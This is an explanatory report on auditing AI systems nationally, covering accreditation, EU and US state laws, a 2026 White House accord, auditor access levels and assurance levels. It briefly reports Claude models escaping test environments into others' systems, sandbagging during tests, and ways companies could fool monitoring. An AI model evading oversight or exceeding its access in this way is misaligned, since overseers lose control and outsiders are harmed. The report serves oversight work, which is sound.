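# Auditing and risk assessment of AI systems at national scale: testing, staffing, standards and organisations

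## What an AI audit is and what changes at national scale

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation that makes or uses it, against stated claims or criteria and reports a conclusion. The auditor might check whether software that ranks job applicants favours men over women, or whether a company that trains a very capable general-purpose model protects it from theft as claimed. The practice borrows from older ones, such as audits of company books and laboratory tests of electrical goods, which exist because the people who rely on the books or goods cannot check them themselves. Auditing a single system is mostly a technical matter, but auditing across a whole country also requires a way of choosing what to examine, a supply of competent auditors, criteria that different auditors can share, and an authority that acts on bad results.

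### Audit, evaluation and assurance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain the vocabulary that testing and certification firms use across industries. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. The object may be a product, a process, a claim or an organisation. Somebody has to set the requirements before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to gather.

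An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It is a test, or set of tests, that measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as how many steps of a cyberattack it completes or how often it gives false medical advice. The result is one source of evidence for an audit. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for products in general. Testing yields information about an object, and the statement that the object meets its requirements comes after someone has reviewed the evidence and reached a decision.

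Carnahan and Phelps also warn about criteria that cover too little. A standard for a coffee pot's cord alone cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe, because it leaves out the heating element. Testing of facial recognition software had a similar gap. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), NIST tested such software regularly for years without measuring demographic differences. It emerged only after Gender Shades, an outside audit from a campaign group called the Algorithmic Justice League, that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

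A good audit gives the public assurance, which is justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves. The amount of assurance depends on what the auditors saw and how thoroughly they examined it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to express that amount.

### The chain from accreditor to public

OSHA, the US federal agency for workplace safety, requires independent approval for many kinds of electrical equipment used at work and leaves the testing to private laboratories it recognises. A laboratory must meet two international standards, one for testing and one for certifying products, as well as OSHA's own policies, and OSHA continues to audit it after recognition. The laboratory tests an appliance against a published safety standard and, if it passes, authorises the manufacturer to apply the laboratory's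 registered mark. Workers can look for that mark even if they know nothing about insulation.

The laboratory provides certification, which ISO defines as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. OSHA's role resembles accreditation, the formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. The formal procedure as a whole is called conformity assessment, and under EU law member states designate "notified bodies" to carry it out.

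Nobody in the chain vouches for everything. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency does not endorse the equipment that a recognised laboratory certifies, and it accepts a laboratory's mark only if it has recognised that laboratory for that test standard and at that site. Similarly, an auditor accredited to check hiring software for bias would have no standing to certify a chatbot's medical advice. The chain ends with accreditation bodies, which, as Carnahan and Phelps explain, declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors. Similar bodies also assess them as a further check.

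For AI, the upper part of the chain hardly exists yet. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) identifies a lack of accreditation as a problem, since no existing certificate of competence in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. UKAS was then still developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Buyers meanwhile go by reputation. Shea Brown, founder of the audit firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate".

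Auditing an AI system is only partly like testing an appliance or auditing financial accounts. A toaster behaves much the same from day to day, and a financial auditor works through a fixed set of books. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, and its developer may change the prompts, filters or tools around it without visibly changing the product. Brundage and colleagues warn that this configuration drift can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

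### Who audits, and what

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a first-party check is made by the product's provider, a second-party check by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer, and a third-party check by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant who performs an internal audit on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, because the classification depends more on control than on employment.

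Writers on AI do not keep to these definitions of second and third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts contractors paid by the developer, including the big accounting firms, as second parties, and only organisations with no contract at all as third parties. Sources also classify regulators differently. ISO/IEC gives consumer-protection regulators as an example of a second party, whereas Raji and colleagues treat the US Food and Drug Administration's examination of a medical AI tool as a third-party audit. The most useful test for a third party is independence from both developer and customer. By that test, a government institute and a hired audit firm can both qualify, but the firm's fee is a reason to ask who chose it and who could have stopped it from publishing.

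Audits also differ in what they examine. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes governance audits of the company that builds a model, model audits before release, and application audits of the products that run on the model. Suppose an employer screens applicants with a tool based on another company's language model. A model audit could measure whether the model reproduces stereotypes. An application audit would be needed to find out whether this tool, with this employer's instructions and applicants, rejects more women than men, and a governance audit to find out what the model's developer does when someone reports the problem.

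Mökander and colleagues argue that the three kinds of audit give meaningful assurance only in combination, with the findings of one feeding into the next, because it is hard to assess a model's risks apart from its use. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from one part "abstraction error". They apply the term to companies as well as products. For example, a model can pass its tests while the firm that owns it secures it poorly.

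### How the practice developed

Outsiders did much of the early work. In the 2010s academics, journalists and campaigners examined the algorithms behind online advertising, tenant screening, hiring and criminal justice, often with no direct access to the systems. Raji and colleagues credit work of this kind with lawsuits, congressional hearings and product redesigns, though they add that it is not conventionally considered auditing. Internal auditing developed at the same time. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) set out an end-to-end framework for organisations to audit the AI systems they develop, and by 2022 many legislative proposals relied on companies to audit themselves.

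Governments began testing the most capable models after Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Attention then moved from models to companies. In 2025 METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels. In December 2026 six American companies agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there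 is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Two workloads

A country that takes all this on has two different jobs. One is auditing frontier developers, the handful of companies whose general-purpose models are at or near the most capable in existence. Their auditors have to consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of the model or of users' data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Much of the evidence is secret for good reason, since a full account of how a model might help somebody make a chemical weapon would itself help them make one. As well as the model, the auditors have to examine board minutes and records of computing use, and interview staff, because a model can do harm even if the company uses it only internally. In December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had the same access as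 ordinary users.

There are thousands of deployed systems, meaning AI products in use for a particular purpose. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds tests for such products, described two to Fathom: an agent that decides whether a customer's challenge to an insurance decision is valid, and an assistant that helps drivers navigate. No ready-made benchmark fits either. The client for the navigation assistant worried about distracted driving, so her team had to invent a test for it. Chowdhury says she and the client start every engagement by working out what "good" means. That suits the individual client, but each job starts from nothing and no two firms' results are comparable, so the approach can't work for a system that must process thousands of products.

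A country also can't solve this by applying the frontier method everywhere. Brundage and colleagues expect cost and time to rise with the level of assurance. The employer with the screening tool usually has no access to the inner workings of the underlying model, and even complete knowledge of them would not settle how the tool treats this employer's applicants. The second workload needs a measure that many auditors can repeat at low cost, and people who know hiring, lending or medicine. Even that may be too much for the least risky products. Carnahan and Phelps describe the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the maker itself attests that its product meets the requirements. Schemes generally use it where a failure would do little damage, or where the law can punish false declarations or get bad products off the market. A national AI scheme could likewise accept declarations in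 these cases and reserve its auditors for the rest.

A fixed calculation is cheap, but it works only when people know the harm beforehand and can see it in the outcomes, as with the bias audits of hiring software whose contents New York City has prescribed. The dangers of a new frontier model are less well understood because the model is new, and a developer that knows the test can prepare for it. Brundage and colleagues look instead to penetration testing, where hired specialists attack a computer system in any way they can think of and combine small weaknesses. Even a clever test of a product's outputs would not reveal poor protection against theft.

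The two jobs are connected. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. This seems too strong for some questions, because a tool's record of accepting and rejecting applicants is evidence about discrimination whatever model the tool runs on. The argument is more persuasive for faults that have not yet shown up in any record, such as a hidden security weakness that every product on the same model inherits.

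### What a national arrangement has to supply

Any audit involves selection, access, testing, judgement, reporting and follow-up, and a national arrangement has to provide for each. Selection means deciding which developers and products to examine, and for what. Public inspectorates have limited capacity, so they tend to inspect where there has been a complaint or an indicator of risk, as Raji and colleagues found in their 2022 comparison of audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields. All of those systems also gave auditors some means of getting confidential information, such as a right to enter premises or read financial records, but outside auditors of AI have mostly had no such access.

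Testing, in a broad sense, covers all evidence gathering, from running evaluations to reading documents. Judgement means comparing that evidence with the criteria, and it works poorly when the criteria are vague. Raji and colleagues point to audits of companies' environmental and social records, whose scope is so broad that a certificate can become "cheap talk".

Reporting determines who learns the result and in how much detail. Companies can use a favourable result in ways the auditor never intended. For example, Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while legal challenges over how it had collected its photographs of faces went unanswered. Follow-up includes making the company fix the problems the auditor found and checking again later. The US Federal Communications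 Commission requires its private certifiers of radio transmitters to take samples of approved products from suppliers or the market, retest them and report every year. An AI audit scheme would need a similar check each time a model changes.

These stages need people, money, standards and organisations, and Britain has published figures on some of them. The UK government estimated that the country's AI assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024, with 524 companies and about 12,500 jobs. Those figures overstate the capacity for independent audits, since third-party providers are a relatively small part of the market. These providers reported difficulty finding staff with skills in machine learning, law and governance, and getting clients to share the information an audit requires. Technical standards were still in development. The government's response included an £11 million fund for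 new assurance methods and a consortium to help develop a profession. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium's work on professional certification, while the National Physical Laboratory and UK AISI are central to its work on measurement.

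## Which developers and systems must be audited

Lawmakers have mostly used three methods to decide what a national audit scheme should examine: size thresholds, lists of risky uses, and registers in which developers or public agencies declare their AI systems. Under many current rules, the companies covered still assess and describe themselves, without an outside examination.

### Thresholds of compute and revenue

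Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier AI laws to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Whoever trains such a model is a frontier developer, and is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the three states' threshold.

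Compute is appealing for practical reasons. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a state department to review the definitions every year and sets criteria for them. A company should be able to determine before training whether the law will apply to it, the determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute meets the first two criteria well because developers budget for it in advance. It meets the third less well because developers hold the records. A test of what the model can do would be closer to the actual danger, but nobody can run one before the model exists.

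Training compute is a poor guide to a model's capability when the developer trains efficiently. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D the number of tokens in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek then built R1 on V3, and by its own results R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best released reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests.

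California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. The EU's rules are more flexible because the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

The revenue condition spares start-ups and universities the heavier duties. Because it also counts affiliates' revenue, a rich group cannot avoid those duties by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. But a laboratory funded by investors could raise billions, train a model using well over 10²⁶ operations, sell nothing, and remain outside the "large" category.

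Compute thresholds also exclude nearly all deployed systems. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. The law therefore places no duties on the maker of a tool that screens job applicants, even if the tool rejects many people.

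### Lists of high-risk uses

A list selects products by their purpose, regardless of the model they run on or the size of the company that sells them. The best-known list is Annex III of the AI Act, which covers fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The Act also treats AI inside certain regulated products, such as medical devices, as high-risk. New York City's law in effect lists only hiring tools.

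A list can miss harmful systems because of how it is worded. For insurance, Annex III names systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Rumman Chowdhury described to Fathom an agent for insurance challenges, which does neither. If a private insurer used it, it would apparently fall outside the list, even though it could wrongly deny somebody a large sum of money.

The Act also exempts a system in a listed field if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted. The provider makes and records this assessment itself, so the party that would pay for compliance is the first to decide whether its system is in scope. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the time the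 Act's amendments became final. These may make it harder for providers to interpret the exemption in their own favour.

Those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed systems would have started. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Broadly, a system already on the market when the duties start is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A vendor of hiring software therefore has a reason to start selling before the duties apply and to avoid significant design changes afterwards.

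### Registers and inventories

Authorities need a register to find out which systems exist, since thresholds and lists don't provide this information, and the register only works if people fill it in. The AI Act requires providers of most listed systems to enter them in an EU database before sale, and public authorities to register their use of such systems. China goes further by making registration a condition for launching many AI services to the public.

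New York and Illinois will both keep registers of developers from 1 January 2027. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, and each state will publish the names of those who have filed. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of that state's law, requires the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. It does not require a list of models, so officials will have to find out elsewhere what the company has trained. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day in both states. Failing to file for a full year would cost a company $365,000, less than a thousandth of the revenue that brings it under the law.

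Public agencies can also keep inventories of their own systems. California law requires the state's Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that a state agency uses, buys, develops or proposes. The inventory does not cover private companies' systems, such as hiring software, and the department relies on agencies to report their own. In 2025 it reported that nearly 200 state bodies had declared no high-risk systems, although the prison service was using software that scores inmates' likelihood of reoffending. That score affects how the state treats people in custody, which is the kind of use the inventory was meant to record.

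Inspectors can still use an incomplete inventory as a starting point, but a random sample drawn from it represents only the agencies and companies that were willing to declare.

### European duties

The EU's AI Act does not usually require an outside audit for systems on its high-risk list. For most of the listed fields, including employment, education and credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, checking its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and then declaring that the system conforms. This first-party check is close to the supplier's declaration that Carnahan and Phelps describe for low-risk goods, although the Act uses it for products it calls high-risk.

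An outside assessor, called a notified body, must examine two kinds of AI system. The first is biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. The second is high-risk AI in regulated products. AI in these products counts as high-risk only if the product's own safety law already requires a third-party assessment, so the notified body examines the AI together with the rest of the product. Market surveillance authorities can also investigate any listed system after it goes on sale and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

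Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act does not require them to hire outside evaluators. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the provider's information is insufficient or when there is reason to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then require safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn, and it can impose fines on the same scale as those for high-risk systems. The Omnibus widened the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

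The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through it, or if they searched in good time and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable when there are few evaluators, but it means that the shortage weakens the duty. Companies that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means. The commitment is also narrower than an audit, because the outsiders evaluate the model while the company remains responsible for judging whether its own safety framework is adequate.

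### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their text. Each requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons, carries out an attack or crime autonomously, or evades control. Each law also requires developers to issue a transparency report when they release a new model and to report serious incidents. The laws differ on whether someone independent must check these documents.

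California does not require any developer to undergo a third-party audit. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties and disclose in its transparency reports how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement.

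New York also ended up without an audit requirement, but its law changed after it was signed, which has confused later accounts. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Between those dates, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual independent audit among the law's requirements. The amendment replaced the whole article, and the new text contains no audit duty. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes this to months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law from 1 January 2027. It may consider further reporting and publication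 requirements, but the text gives it no express power to order an audit.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) says the law moves from having companies document their risk management to having them show that it works, and compares it to the audit requirements for online platforms in the EU's Digital Services Act.

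The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

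The main difficulty is that developers largely set the criteria for their own audits. Illinois prescribes ten topics for the framework, from capability thresholds to the security of model weights, but the developer decides what to promise on each, and the auditor checks the company against those promises. A developer can therefore make the audit easier to pass by promising less. The law discourages this somewhat by making the framework public, so critics can see how weak it is, and by requiring a developer that weakens its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. Neither measure would help much if every developer made equally modest promises.

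The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have an audit done carries the same fines. An unfavourable audit report carries no fine in itself, but it would be an obvious source of evidence that a developer had not followed its framework. Redactions may limit its value, because even the attorney general's copy can leave out trade secrets and security details.

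The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little record of compliance to examine. The law sets no date for the first report, so it may come later than that.

Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if the federal rule required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. No such rule exists yet. Bills in Congress would create a federal regulator, and the administration has meanwhile made a voluntary agreement with the largest companies.

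### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The White House's later statement gives Musk's company as SpaceX.

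The accord contains four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls, and the company's monitoring and detection, work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems it identifies.
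3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The point about unintended access followed recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own, as Mascellino recounts. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they acknowledged in the accord that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

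The original text had no dates, but the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

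The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so a company may hire one before it has settled which standards the auditor should check it against. The companies also set those standards internally, so they can choose easy promises, as companies in Illinois can, but without having to cover Illinois's ten compulsory topics. In the December statement, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which is looser than the September commitment to assess whether controls work. An auditing firm that ran a few evaluations could plausibly claim to be monitoring safety.

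None of the December dates is a deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan notes, and there is no penalty. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding while saying that AI companies should police themselves. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or give them to the government. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but under the commitments the auditor's report goes to the company's own directors.

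The accord applies only to the six companies that signed it, so it is simpler than any threshold but easier to avoid. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord will still bring outside auditors into the leading American developers a year before Illinois law requires them, and a company that has already hired an auditor may find the state's audit easier to accept.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Covers | Examiner | Trigger | After a bad result |
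|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses from 2 December 2027; AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 | Usually the provider; a notified body for regulated products and some biometric systems | Placing a system on the market or substantially modifying it; later investigation by an authority | No lawful sale; correction or withdrawal; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
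| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | The provider; the AI Office if it chooses; external evaluators under the Code of Practice | A new model under the Code; insufficient information or a suspected systemic risk for the AI Office | Safeguards, restriction or withdrawal; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer | A new or substantially modified model | No outside result; fines up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework |
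| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, from 1 January 2027 | The developer | A new or substantially modified model | No outside result; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds; audits from 1 January 2028 | An independent third party that the developer hires | Every year | Published report with recommendations; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the developer broke its framework |
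| White House accord | Six signatories | An external auditor or evaluator that the company hires | Hiring by 31 December 2026; no date for an audit | Report to a board committee; no penalty |

A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would face a fine of at most 0.2% of its revenue for a first violation in Illinois. In Europe, the maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million, or about 3% of its revenue. The European maximum rises with turnover, while the American amounts are fixed. A $3 million fine is trivial for the largest developers, and the public report is probably the stronger sanction.

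What triggers an audit matters as much when products change quickly. Auditors in Illinois check once a year whether a company followed its procedures over that year, and the company may release several models between audits. Each new model comes with a transparency report, but the developer writes it. Only the European Code links outside testing to individual models, and only for companies that chose to sign it.

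None of the American regimes in the table covers ordinary deployed systems. A lender's scoring tool or a hospital's triage assistant falls below every compute threshold unless its maker also trains frontier models, and even then the state laws cover only catastrophic risks. European rules list many such products, but for most of them the company that sells the product does the assessment.

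## How deep an audit goes and what access it needs

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise external evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code doesn't define the word. In practice the companies decide how much access to give. UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An "audit" can mean anything from a few days of typing questions into a model to months of reading its developer's records, so the public needs a way to tell how much each audit has established.

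### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This is enough to prove that a problem exists, for example when the model writes working attack code. If the auditor finds no problem, that is much weaker evidence that there is none, because a better prompt might have revealed one.

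*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Auditors can learn a lot about many deployed systems this way. For example, they can send a hiring tool thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores, without knowing anything about the model.

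Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or its log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. If a model writes a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the auditor can feed that answer in and add up the values for its tokens to get its probability in one pass. Activations can help auditors investigate sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test.

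White-box access lets an auditor examine the whole model, including its weights, and train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) explains that this permits stronger attacks and more thorough study of how the model works. White-box access also gives the best evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model still fails at a dangerous task after the auditor has trained it on that task, the failure is stronger evidence than any number of unsuccessful prompts.

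To check whether a company followed its own release procedure, an auditor also needs what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the findings of internal tests. The same material improves the technical work, because the auditor can use the company's own results to decide what to investigate.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels and match them to phrases in the Code. They read "best practice" as black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update; "the state of the art" as grey-box access, which suits a significant jump in capability; and "more innovative" processes as white-box access. This matching is their own interpretation. The access labels aren't standard either, so an audit report should list exactly what the auditors saw. For example, Charnock and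 colleagues class log-probabilities as grey-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues include them in the black-box access of their lowest assurance level.

### Models without safeguards and records of compute

A public chatbot refuses many requests, and filters block others. If it doesn't explain how to grow a pathogen, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard stopped the answer. Auditors therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, with the filters turned off. Testing this version shows what someone could get in the worst case, by defeating the safeguards or by stealing the weights and running the model without safeguards.

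The auditor can also use the result to decide what to do next. If the helpful-only version fails at the task even with skilled prompting, the safeguards matter little for that risk. If it succeeds, the company's safety claim depends on the safeguards, and the auditor should spend the remaining time trying to break them.

Records of compute also help auditors detect models they don't know about. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day in total. If the company can't explain what a tenth of the chips were doing, those chips could have trained a model above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Brundage and colleagues call this check compute accounting. They consider it technically hard to do well, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take many of the figures on trust.

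### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine auditors' access, time and methods with how much they take on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues guess, very roughly, that costs would rise from $300,000 for a small audit at the lowest level to several million dollars a year at the highest.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
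|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no sign of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; compute records; decision records; the company's safety case, its structured argument that the system is safe enough | The auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and found that it had followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026 |
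| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, tamper-evident logs and inspections of sites at short notice | The company has kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

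At AAL-1, the auditors run private tests for dangerous capabilities and do limited red-teaming, which means attacking the system as a hostile user would. They read what the company gives them and ask key staff who reports to whom. This can expose abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between policies and documents. It won't reveal that staff ignore a written procedure or that the company is running an undisclosed model, because the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call such a light examination an audit.

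AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations, which can expose cherry-picked results, and compare release checklists with how staff in several departments say decisions are made. They also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one in public use. These checks should reveal sloppy practice, but they might miss problems in a team outside the sample or a long-running effort to hide something. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

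At AAL-3, auditors follow training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, study the models' internals, and use automated monitoring to detect changes. They should catch most concealment, including large secret training runs if the compute records are good enough. A company could still deceive them by compromising the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

AAL-4 auditors assume that a well-resourced company is actively trying to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the same claims, make unannounced visits and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing. The approach is modelled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think such audits may one day be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. These auditors could still miss a completely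 new method of evasion.

### What auditors have tried so far

METR has published the clearest examples. For the 2025 sabotage review that Brundage and colleagues place at AAL-1, Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report and an internal critique of it, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider study in the first half of 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

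Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Three weeks later, METR published what it calls a high-access assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In an accompanying paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

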